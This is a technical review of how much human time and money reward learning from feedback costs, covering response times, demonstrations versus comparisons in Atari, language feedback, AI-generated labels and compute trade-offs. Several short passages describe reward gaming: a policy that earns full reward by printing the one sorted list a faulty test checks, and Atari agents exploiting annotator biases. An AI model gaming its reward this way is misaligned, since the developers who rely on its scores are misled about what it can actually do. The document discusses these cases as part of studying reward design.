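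The researchers tested this in simulations based on three existing datasets. They fixed the total time a person could spend responding, rather than the number of queries. When the time ran out, the software had to pick the person's favourite option. It made fewer errors when it used response times along with choices than when it used choices alone. Response times helped when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

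Another reason to ask easy questions is that, in the same model, they yield more information per unit of time. Suppose the strength of a preference is known, but not which option the person favours. With $u = 2$, the choice yields 0.87 bits in 0.48 units of time. With $u = 0.5$, it yields 0.16 bits in 0.92 units. The easy question yields information about ten times as fast because its answer is more reliable and comes sooner. The real ratio would be smaller, since people also need a fixed time to take in any question before they begin to decide.

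That fixed time makes the method harder to apply to clips, because the software has to subtract it to get the decision time, and with clips that time includes most of the viewing. A person may replay a clip, answer before it ends, or take a long time because a difference is hard to see rather than unimportant. The method averages over repeated answers to the same query, but reward learning normally shows each pair to one person once. If several people share the labelling, the software needs an estimate of $a$ for each of them, or it will treat a cautious annotator as one with weak preferences.

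## Comparing different kinds of feedback fairly

Besides comparing clips, a person can demonstrate a task, rate a single attempt, correct a movement, stop the agent when it goes wrong, or tell it what to change. Counting answers is a poor way to compare these kinds of feedback, because one answer can be a button press or ten minutes of play. Hours of human time are a better measure, but they still leave out some important differences.

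### What one answer contains

A single demonstration implies many comparisons. Someone who shows a robot the best path from a doorway to a table implies that this path is at least as good as every other path from the doorway. If there are 1,000 possible paths, one flawless demonstration settles 999 comparisons. It does not show which path is second best, or which path to take when starting from the window.

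A comparison ranks only one pair of paths, but those paths can start anywhere. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can therefore narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections can. But the proof covers everything each kind of feedback could ever reveal, not how many answers that would take, so a single demonstration could still provide as much information as hundreds of comparisons.

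*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning one reward from several kinds of feedback. The method uses a separate formula for each kind to calculate how likely an answer would be under a given reward. On a small grid, demonstrations made the learned reward reliable along the expert's route but left much of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the learned reward was sometimes high for squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal and little else. Stop signals showed which areas to avoid, but not where to go instead.

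### What equal time leaves unequal

Two methods given equal human time may require different skills, and an expert's hour usually costs more than a non-expert's. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared clips of Atari games, while an expert game tester provided the demonstrations.

The hours can also differ in effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, to compare two ways of teaching a robot. People who answered preference queries rated the physical demand 3.8 on average, while people who corrected the robot by moving its arm rated it 31.7. The paper took the 31.7 from an earlier study with different participants, 12 in each group, so the format may not explain the whole gap, though moving a robot arm is clearly harder work than pressing buttons for the same length of time.

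Mistakes may also matter more in one kind of feedback than in another. Baur and colleagues corrupted one kind of simulated feedback at a time, while the reward model still assumed that the answers were reliable. On two grid tasks, an agent that learned from all four kinds kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were corrupt, but only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were. The sizes of these corruptions can't be compared on a common scale, so the result doesn't prove that demonstrations are always the most fragile. It does show that an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of feedback it applies to.

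### Demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether demonstrations reduce the need for comparisons. They used the six games from the earlier table of scores and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. Their agents learned in four ways:

- from demonstrations alone, by imitation
- from comparisons alone
- from both
- from both, with extra labels that the software generated automatically.

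When demonstrations were available, the policy first learned to copy the expert, and it kept training on the expert's play throughout the run. The software generated the extra labels by pairing each clip of the agent's early behaviour with a demonstration clip and recording the demonstration as better. The first 500 comparisons contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels without taking more of the annotator's time.

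Every set-up with comparisons ran on the full schedule of 6,800 labels and on the three shorter schedules, mostly with a synthetic annotator. When demonstrations were added, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation in seven of the nine games.

Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. It hurt performance in Enduro, because the expert averaged only 641 points and the agents could do much better without copying the expert. It had no significant effect in the other four games, except possibly Seaquest. The automatic labels helped in the three games that are hard to explore, but they hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall.

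### The time spent demonstrating

Ibarz and colleagues state that demonstrations "typically" halve the human time needed to reach the same performance. Their main text describes a figure as showing performance by human time, but its horizontal axis gives the number of labels, which leaves out the time people spend giving demonstrations.

The paper's appendix does include demonstration time, in a plot of each game's score against total human hours. The plot uses the rates given earlier, 750 labels an hour and 15 steps of play a second. The next table applies the same rates to the demonstration lengths listed in the paper.

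| Game | Demonstration time | Labels a person could give in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 43 minutes | 537 |
| Breakout | 12 minutes | 145 |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | 584 |
| Hero | 37 minutes | 457 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | 249 |
| Pong | 20 minutes | 246 |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | 151 |
| Q*bert | 84 minutes | 1,048 |
| Seaquest | 64 minutes | 798 |

Halving the full schedule saves about four and a half hours of labelling, but the demonstrations take 12 to 84 minutes. Total human time therefore falls by 35% to 48%, depending on the game.

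Counting the time spent on demonstrations changes the comparison more when the labelling schedule is short. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The first agent used a sixth of the labels but about a third of the human time, because it needed 1.5 hours of labelling and 1.4 hours of play instead of 9.1 hours of labelling.

So the missing demonstration time doesn't overturn the claim. The word "typically" is harder to defend, because a factor of two is at best a summary of nine very different games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress on any schedule, so there is no comparison-only labelling time to halve. In most of the other games, demonstrations made little difference or did harm.

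The evidence from real annotators is also incomplete. The contractors labelled only runs that had demonstrations, so every comparison of runs with and without demonstrations depends on synthetic labels. The demonstration times count only recorded play, not the expert's practice or any abandoned attempts. But the expert could have recorded less, since a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, already improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

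The comparison also depends on wages. In Q*bert, 84 minutes of expert demonstrations replaced 5,667 labels, or about 7.6 hours of an annotator's work. The demonstrations are cheaper if the expert's hourly wage is less than 5.4 times the annotator's.

### Language instead of a choice

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot make one attempt and types a comment on how to improve it, such as "move farther from the stove". The user study that tests language feedback against comparisons first appeared in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024).

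A network represents both attempts and comments as lists of numbers. Adding the numbers for a comment to those for an attempt, $\tau$, gives an imaginary improved attempt, $\hat\tau$. The reward model learns to prefer $\hat\tau$ to $\tau$. It also learns to prefer $\hat\tau$ to $k$ other imaginary attempts, $\tilde\tau_1$ to $\tilde\tau_k$, each based on a comment that the person could have made but didn't. In the earlier paper, the loss for one comment is

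$$-\ln P(\hat\tau \succ \tau) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P(\hat\tau \succ \tilde\tau_j)$$

Dividing by $k$ keeps the derived comparisons from counting as $k$ separate answers, which was the trouble with the labels from cluster rankings.

Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons. Five people started with comments and five with comparisons. After every five queries, they rated the attempt that the learned reward ranked highest. The robot chose from 32 recorded attempts, so the experiment involved no policy training.

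Over the 20 queries, people rated the chosen attempts significantly higher with language feedback than with comparisons. Language also scored 23.9% higher on average in the survey afterwards. A comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing, so 20 comments took about as long as 18 comparisons. Language would therefore probably still do better if both methods were given equal human time. Participants were more divided on which method they liked.

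| Participants satisfied that the method was | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

How much time comments save probably depends on how long each attempt lasts, because a person has to watch only one attempt to comment but two to compare. If an attempt lasts 10 seconds and choosing takes 2, a comparison takes 22 seconds. A comment that takes 11.3% less time would take 19.5 seconds, including 9.5 for thinking and typing. With the 1.5-second clips used for simulated robots, a comparison would take 5 seconds and a comment 11.

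The same ten participants had also practised giving language feedback in an earlier study, where they gave up to ten rounds of comments and no comparisons. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the later study, and practice alone could plausibly explain an 11% difference in speed.

Even the ratings may depend on the format. They fell between the fifth and tenth comments, and Yang and colleagues suggest that people may be more lenient when they have watched the robot fewer times. For the same number of queries, people who give comments have watched half as many attempts.

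Language feedback also takes time to set up. To train the network, the researchers first collected 321 robot attempts and 496 sentences, many of them produced by a language model. If each attempt took a minute to record, the recording alone took more than five hours. At the invented times above, the 200 comments in the study would have saved about 8 minutes. Later users could reuse the network, but only for objects in its training data.

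In a third study, with ten other people, Hirota and colleagues used expected information gain to choose which attempts to show. This raised survey scores by 8.31% over random choice.

### A price for each format

A system can also choose the format of its next query as it learns. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies this to a robot that has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. A person can approve or reject actions, correct them, pick the safer of two, or demonstrate a safe one. The robot can also use a record of where the person looks.

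Each format $f$ has a cost $C(f)$, which stands for the person's time or mental effort, and a probability $\psi(f)$ that the person will answer. In round $t$, the software chooses the format with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f \, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

The second term favours formats with few answers so far, where $n_f$ is the number of answers, and the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The paper calls $V_f$ the information gain but computes it as the gap between the answers and what the robot has learned from them. A small gap is good, so $V_f$ is in the denominator. The software subtracts the cost of each query from a fixed budget.

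Suppose approvals have an answer probability of 0.9, a cost of 1 and a gap of 0.5, while corrections have 0.6, 4 and 0.1. The first term is 1.8 for approvals and 1.5 for corrections. If corrections cost 3 instead of 4, their first term rises to 2 and corrections score higher, assuming the second term is equal. A modest difference in cost can change the choice, so the costs need to be accurate.

Anand and Saisubramanian did not measure how much time and effort each kind of feedback takes. An expert sets these values by hand, or the system learns them from earlier interactions. They tested the system with simulated answers and existing recordings, and assumed every answer was immediate and accurate. Combining time and effort in one number also hides a judgement about how many minutes of easy watching equal a minute of hard thought.

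The simulations show why counting queries would mislead. Corrections reduced side effects with few queries, but they require a person to supervise the robot constantly. The value of a format also depended on what came before it, which no fixed conversion rate between formats could capture. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, but after them in the vase task.

### Equal numbers of samples

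Baur and colleagues set their budgets in samples, where a sample is one comparison, rating, demonstration or stop signal. The main experiments used a fixed number of each kind, which on the grid tasks was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 1 demonstration and 256 stop signals. An agent that learned from all four kinds had 385 samples, while one that learned only from demonstrations had 1.

Another test checked whether the combination won only because it had more feedback. It gave every combination the same total, 64 samples on the grids and 256 in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. A search program decided how to divide the total between the kinds of feedback. In the next table, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 is roughly the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

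| Task | All four kinds, full allocation | All four kinds, equal total | Best result with the equal total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 100.0 | 61.9 | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 100.0 | 52.9 | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) |
| Grid with a trap | 95.3 | 46.3 | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) |
| LunarLander | 93.5 | 112.4 | 115.7 (demonstrations only) |

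On the grids, the advantage of using all four kinds disappeared. In LunarLander, the combination did well but demonstrations alone did slightly better.

The grid results are a little strange. A mix of four kinds should do almost as well as the best pair, because the search could have given nearly all 64 samples to that pair. Most likely, 125 to 200 trials were too few to find a good split between four kinds, though the scores also varied widely from run to run. The search scored each split by the true reward, which would not be available in practice.

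The same number of samples can also take very different amounts of human time. The search could use up to 16 demonstrations on a grid. If a rating took 3 seconds and a demonstration took a minute, 64 ratings would take about 3 minutes, while 16 demonstrations and 48 ratings would take about 18 minutes. The feedback was simulated, so there are no real times to use. The same problem affects the preliminary tests in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which trained agents on five kinds of synthetic feedback.

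### Trading labelling for computation

Even accurate human times aren't enough to show which method is cheaper if one of them needs much more computation. Suppose method A needs 60 minutes of labelling and 10 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and method B reaches the same performance with 20 minutes of labelling and 60 GPU-hours. B is three times as efficient in human time, but A is six times as efficient in GPU time.

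At \$1 per GPU-hour and a wage of $w$ dollars an hour, A costs $w + 10$ and B costs $w/3 + 60$. They cost the same when $w$ is 75.

| Annotator's hourly wage | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| \$15 | \$25 | \$65 |
| \$75 | \$85 | \$85 |
| \$150 | \$160 | \$110 |

A is cheaper below \$75 an hour and B is cheaper above it. In general, the break-even wage is

$$w^* = p \times \frac{G_B - G_A}{T_A - T_B}$$

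where $p$ is the price of a GPU-hour, $G$ is the number of GPU-hours and $T$ is the labelling time in hours. If GPU-hours cost 50 cents, the break-even wage falls to \$37.50. A crowdworker and a doctor could therefore have good reason to use different methods on the same task, and so could the same laboratory in two different years.

Set-up time can matter just as much. If B also needs 30 minutes of paid instruction, a single run takes 50 minutes of human time and the break-even wage rises to \$300. If the instruction is spread over ten runs, it adds only 3 minutes to each, and the break-even wage falls to about \$81.

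### What to report

A study that compares kinds of feedback should include the following.

1. Real timings for each type of query. When formats differ, an assumed time per answer can decide the result, as it did in the invented examples above.

2. Whole curves rather than results at one budget. In Beamrider, agents without demonstrations did best with few labels and then got worse, while agents with demonstrations improved as labels were added. The gap between them depends on where the researcher stops.

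3. Results for each method on its own best schedule, with equal effort spent on tuning. A shared schedule, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' two set-ups, can handicap one of the methods. If tuning uses human answers, they belong in the total.

4. Realistic errors for synthetic annotators. People's mistakes are not just random slips. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators marked down clips in which the character died, though the game doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it sometimes paid the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit at the restart. An annotator that errs at random 10% of the time would reproduce neither problem. Human errors don't always do much damage, though. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different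 ratings to attempts with similar returns, yet agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

5. Separate results for several people. Yang and colleagues found that response times varied more for comments than for comparisons. The average for one fast typist would be a poor guide to how long other people need.

6. Checks for practice and fatigue. Participants should have equal practice with each method, and the order should vary between them. Sessions should last as long as they would in real use, because 20 comments can't show how quickly someone types the five-hundredth.

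7. Set-up and pretraining costs, with the number of runs or users that share them. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether five hours of preparation is trivial or most of the bill.

8. Computation, with the cost of one run separate from the cost of the whole study. Baur and colleagues report about 2 minutes for a single run on a grid and 15 minutes on the other tasks, but their final experiments used about 270,000 processor-hours because they tested so many configurations. Someone who adopts the method pays for the runs and for whatever part of the search they have to repeat.

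### The cost of timing people

One objection to timed user studies is that they take a lot of participants' time and their results are noisy. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, ten experts spent about two hours each to produce a total of 7 hours of feedback that counted, and the sample was still too small for statistical significance. Most laboratories could not repeat this for five kinds of feedback on six tasks.

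But researchers don't have to time a full training run. They can publish the number of queries of each type, $n_f$, with an estimate of the seconds each type takes, $s_f$:

$$T = T_{\text{set-up}} + \sum_f n_f \, s_f$$

A reader who doubts the time estimates can then replace them without repeating the experiment. Ibarz and colleagues' appendix makes this possible for Q*bert. At 3 seconds per label instead of 4.8, the full schedule without demonstrations takes 5.7 hours, and the shortest schedule with demonstrations takes 2.3. At 5 seconds, the figures are 9.4 and 3.0 hours, so demonstrations save time in either case.

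Recalculation fails when a method tends to select queries that take longer than average to answer. A timing model also cannot predict what mistakes people would have made. Researchers therefore still need to show people a sample of the queries each method selected and record both their answers and their response times.

This can be a small study. Ten people answering 60 comparisons each, at 5 seconds per comparison, would spend 50 minutes in total. Even if the standard deviation of the times were as large as their average, 600 independent answers would give the average with a standard error of about 4%. One person's answer times tend to be similar, so the true error would be larger. Such a study could easily detect a threefold difference in speed, but detecting an 11% difference might require many more people.

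## Whether human time still limits the training of language models

Anyone can see in a second or two that a simulated robot has fallen over. Comparing two summaries takes longer because a person has to read both and the original text, and judging a proof or a program may require a specialist. Language models also cost more to train. An Atari run took about \$25 of machine time, while training a language model can take thousands of GPU-hours.

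### From seconds to minutes

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the loop to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities. Then they read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better.

The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons, which they said took "thousands of labeler hours". The average comparison would have taken just under two minutes if the total was 2,000 hours, or more than four and a half minutes if it was 5,000. Some of this time went on quality control, because 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool that several people answered.

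The answers were also less reliable than those about Atari clips. Labellers agreed with the researchers on about 73% of the training comparisons. If the researchers' choice counts as correct, each answer to an evenly balanced comparison gives about 0.16 bits. At two minutes per comparison, an hour of labelling gives about 5 bits, compared with a few hundred from the Atari contractors. This estimate is somewhat unfair to the labellers, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time in one sample. But even if all 30 answers in an hour were correct, they would give at most 30 bits.

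Taking the majority answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. By the same formula, this increases the information from about 0.15 to 0.22 bits but takes three times as much human time, so it made sense to collect only one label for most comparisons.

The cost of human time also kept Stiennon and colleagues from fairly testing comparisons against demonstrations. Labellers would have had to spend about as much time writing good summaries as they spent comparing them, which the team judged "prohibitively expensive".

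### The larger cost was not the binding one

The final reinforcement learning run for the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours. Suppose labelling took 2,000 hours at \$15 an hour and a GPU-hour cost \$2 (both prices are invented). Labelling would then cost \$30,000 and the run about \$15,400.

Extra money would probably have improved the reward model more if spent on larger networks than on labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8%. Doubling the labels again would have cost another \$30,000. Doubling the size of every network would have roughly doubled the cost of the run, adding \$15,400. On these figures, \$1,000 buys about 0.04% of accuracy from labelling and 0.12% from larger networks.

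The calculation is rough because it extends both trends beyond the sizes tested and assumes someone has already paid to pretrain the larger network (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text). Even so, labelling could easily have been the larger cost without being the one that limited training.

Pretraining makes an even bigger difference in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. Training on the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ calculations a second for a day.) Pretraining GPT-3, the model they started from, had taken 3,640, so the two later stages together needed less than 2% as much computing.

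The contractors' work had a large effect for that price. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A company has to weigh the cost of labelling against 65 petaflop/s-days of computation if it already owns a pretrained model, or 3,705 if it starts from nothing.

### Labels written by a language model

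Developers can also have a language model write the labels, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The idea came from Bai and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* (2022). According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), a model supplied the harmlessness labels in that work, but people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two sources of labels directly. They gave a language model the rating instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and asked it to explain which was better. They then used the probabilities it assigned to replying "1" and "2" as the label, so a label could be 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. The order of the candidates can sway a model's choice, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

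They estimated the price of an AI label at 6 cents, based on OpenAI's GPT-4 prices at the time. Each of the two passes used 830 tokens (words or parts of words) of input at 3 cents per thousand and 61 tokens of output at 6 cents per thousand. They estimated the price of a human label at 67 cents, based on Google's list price of about 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. Neither estimate includes set-up, and the human one is based on a price per word rather than on measured time.

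The price gap between human and model labels has since widened. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of a human preference label at \$1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above \$10, and the cost of a label from a leading model at less than a cent.

The next table compares results with the two sources of labels. The baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning.

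| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: people preferred them to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: people preferred it to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: people judged the answer harmless | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new human choices, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Same, helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
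| Same, harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% |

When people compared the two policies' summaries, they chose each half the time. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, yet the policies trained with those AI-label reward models did about as well or better. Lee and colleagues also trained one reward model on both kinds of label for the summaries, but it did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

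AI labels replaced human time in training, but the rest of the experiment still needed it. Three people ranked each of about 2,000 sets of answers, which would take 200 hours at two minutes per ranking. The researchers also needed human labels to choose the instructions for the labelling model. The model's labels agreed with people's 76.1% of the time under one version of the instructions and 78.0% under another, and people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the better version 59% of the time. Measuring that two-point difference in agreement required a few thousand human labels.

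### Sending people to the hard cases

People can label part of a dataset and leave the rest to a model. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on the result. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. They kept the label where agreement was strong and reversed it, without human review, where disagreement was strongest. People labelled the doubtful pairs ranked next to the reversed ones, and the researchers repeated each human-labelled pair four times in the training data so that the much larger number of AI labels would not outweigh it. They then trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

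They ran this process on a quarter of each of two datasets, with the following results.

| | Chatbot conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in the full dataset | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Human labels used | 6%, about 9,700 | 7%, about 6,500 |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after adding human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |

The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. In a separate test that started from a weaker labelling model, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when human labels were used.

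The 6% and 7% figures make the method look better than it is, though. The "human" answers in the experiment came from existing datasets, and Xu and colleagues had cleaned them beforehand. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, 25% of those for conversations and 20% of those for summaries. Both the answers and the test therefore drew on every human label in the dataset. Cleaned labels are also more consistent than people are, so another reward model can probably learn them more easily.

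The savings in human time would still be large if real annotators produced them too. Doubtful pairs probably take longer to judge than ordinary ones, but each would have to take more than 14 times as long to cancel the savings.

How much people add also depends on the task. Xu and colleagues trained policies on each set of labels and had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare their answers with those of the starting model. On conversations, the policy trained on AI labels alone won 49.2% of the time, no better than the starting model, while the policies trained on the cleaned human labels and on the mixture won 55.7% and 58.1%. On summaries, the figures were 59.2%, 60.2% and 62.3%, so human labels added much less.

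Later work decides for each comparison whether a person or an AI should label it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier method called HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform under different ways of dividing the comparisons between human and AI labellers, and picks the best division. HyPER's experiments covered the reward model and the selection of the best of several answers, but not the training of a policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* trains a policy using human labels for selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest. It selects the comparisons so that the labels represent the preferences of different groups of users.

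People can also use AI tools while they label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports two agreement rates for each method. People without AI tools reached 81% and 76%. A language model with human curation reached 87% and 77%, and adding retrieved examples raised these rates to 93% and 84%. The rates without AI tools were probably lower partly because annotators are not experts in every mathematical or coding problem. The rates don't measure how much human time each method took.

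### Fewer comparisons, chosen better

A developer can also keep using human labels but collect fewer of them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and the software showed a labeller the pair for which the predictions of 100 versions of the reward model's final layers differed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method performed as well as a standard method that used 200,000, all collected before the policy began training.

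At two minutes per comparison, the method would cut labelling from about 6,700 hours to under 670. The abstract also projects a thousandfold gain at a million labels, but this comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data. Generating 16 answers instead of two takes more computing, but at \$1 per label the method would save \$180,000 on labelling, which could go toward that computing.

The annotator was synthetic, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It answers at once, whereas human labellers would delay training. The 20,000 labels arrive in about 312 batches, and the policy changes after each. If 64 people were on call and each answered one question per batch in two minutes, the labelling alone would take more than ten hours. One person would need over two hours per batch. Stiennon and colleagues had instead sent labellers large batches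 between rounds of training, as part of their effort to improve label quality. A laboratory that wants the tenfold saving might have to give up some of that quality control.

The pairs the software chose could also take more or less time to judge than those it skipped. In one of the paper's examples, it skipped two wordings of the same answer and chose "positive" against "neutral", which is a quicker decision. In another, it skipped two nearly identical sentences and chose two explanations several times as long.

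### Programs and rubrics as graders

A program can grade some answers without relying on opinion. It can compare the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and return a reward of 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It works only where a program can check for success. For other tasks, a person can write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a language model checks each item and adds up the points.

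With either method, people spend time on each task instead of on each answer. Suppose a specialist takes an hour to write a problem and its tests, and the policy attempts it 1,000 times. Each reward then takes 3.6 seconds of human time, about the same as a comparison of Atari clips. But the specialist's hour may cost far more than an annotator's. And once the policy solves the problem every time, it learns nothing from further attempts, so somebody has to write a harder one.

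A wrong label affects one comparison, but a faulty test gives the wrong reward on every attempt that exposes the fault, and training pushes the policy towards those attempts. If the tests for a sorting program use only one list, a policy can earn full reward by printing that list in sorted order. People therefore have to read some of the highest-scoring answers as well as write the tests.

### What the labelling bill counts

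The demand for specialists has led some researchers to argue that human data now costs more than computing. In a 2025 blog post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the combined estimated 2024 revenues of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, with the cost of computing for six leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost.

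The two totals do not cover the same things. The labelling total is a year's sales to all customers, including labels for models that were never released, and it includes the labelling companies' profits. The computing total covers only the final training runs of six models. Zhu and Kang call it a marginal cost because it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. But a developer needs that research to reach the final run. If final runs made up less than about a third of the computing spent on these models, computing cost more than labelling.

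Their growth figures are harder to accept. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. If both figures describe totals, labelling must have cost only about 5% as much as computing in 2023. They also attribute the 88-fold figure largely to one company, Mercor, whose annual revenue grew from \$1 million to \$100 million. That growth could not produce an 88-fold rise in a total that included about \$870 million from Scale AI, so the figure is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

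The post also examines two models whose developers published their computing costs. For both, Zhu and Kang assume that a human-made training example costs \$100.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training computation | \$500,000 | \$360 |
| Training examples | about 140,000 | 600 |
| Cost of examples at \$100 each | \$14 million | \$60,000 |
| Ratio of data cost to computing cost | 28 | 167 |
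| Price per example at which the costs are equal | \$3.57 | \$0.60 |

The last row is more useful because it doesn't assume a price. Paying people to write every example for SkyRL-SQL would have cost more than the computing at \$1 or more per example, the human price for a single comparison, and certainly at a specialist's price for a problem with a checked solution. For MiniMax-M1, it would depend on how difficult the examples were. The \$14 million is what people would have charged, not what MiniMax spent, and examples taken from public collections or written by another model cost much less. The computing figures also leave out pretraining, which for InstructGPT, the model OpenAI trained from GPT-3, took more than 50 times as much computing as everything after it.

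Two other arguments about the cost of data are easy to confuse with this one. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the books, articles and code used to train 64 models. Most of the original writers wrote for other reasons and received nothing from the developers, so the argument concerns what they deserve rather than what limits training. In *A Stargate for Data*, the commentator willdepue predicts that spending on data will pass \$100 billion a year by 2030 and argues that laboratories should come to invest as much in data as in computing, which presupposes that they do not do so yet.

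The published figures are not enough to determine whether human data or computing costs a leading developer more. Human data that specialists write from scratch probably costs more than the computing for the later stages of training, but total computing, including pretraining and failed experiments, probably costs more than human data. Comparing these costs would not show which input limits training.

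### The case that AI labels remove the limit

Human labour costs about the same each year, while labelling models get better and cheaper. At a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, AI labels are 100 times cheaper. For summaries and helpful dialogue, people liked policies trained on AI labels as much as those trained on human labels. When a program can check the answer, only computing power limits the supply of rewards.

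People still have to check the AI labels, but the amount of checking does not grow with the number of labels. If a labelling model agrees with people about 90% of the time, a developer needs about 384 human judgements to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points, whether the model writes ten thousand labels or ten billion. At five minutes each, those judgements take 32 hours.

Better data doesn't have to come from human experts either. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, and that AI systems will be able to test their work on some real tasks and correct it. On this view, human labelling was a way to start the process, and developers need less of it with each generation of models.

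### The case that AI labels move the limit

The argument that human time still limits training starts from the different kinds of mistakes that humans and models make when labelling. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias. Averaging over many labels reduces noise but not bias. If a labelling model always prefers longer answers, collecting more of its labels repeats the mistake, and the policy learns to write long answers. More cheap labels do not correct this bias. Consistent with this, the runs without human labels in Xu and colleagues' experiment stayed at about 75%.

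The rule holds only roughly for people. If three labellers each agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority answer would agree 81% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 77% agreement, so either the labellers shared some mistakes or the researchers' own answers were noisy.

Noisy reference answers are a more serious problem for the 32-hour check. A flawless labelling model would agree only 73% of the time with a person who is right 73% of the time. A flawed model could reach the same score by making some of the same mistakes as that person, and collecting more judgements of the same quality would not distinguish the two models. A new sample is also needed whenever the policy starts to produce a new kind of answer, and fewer people can judge the answers as they get harder.

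Better reference answers take more human time per item. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries separately, they agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on the difficulty. Discussing the pairs first raised agreement to about 95%. Each discussion takes the time of several qualified people to produce a single label. Any developer could spare that time for 384 comparisons, but none could for 64,832.
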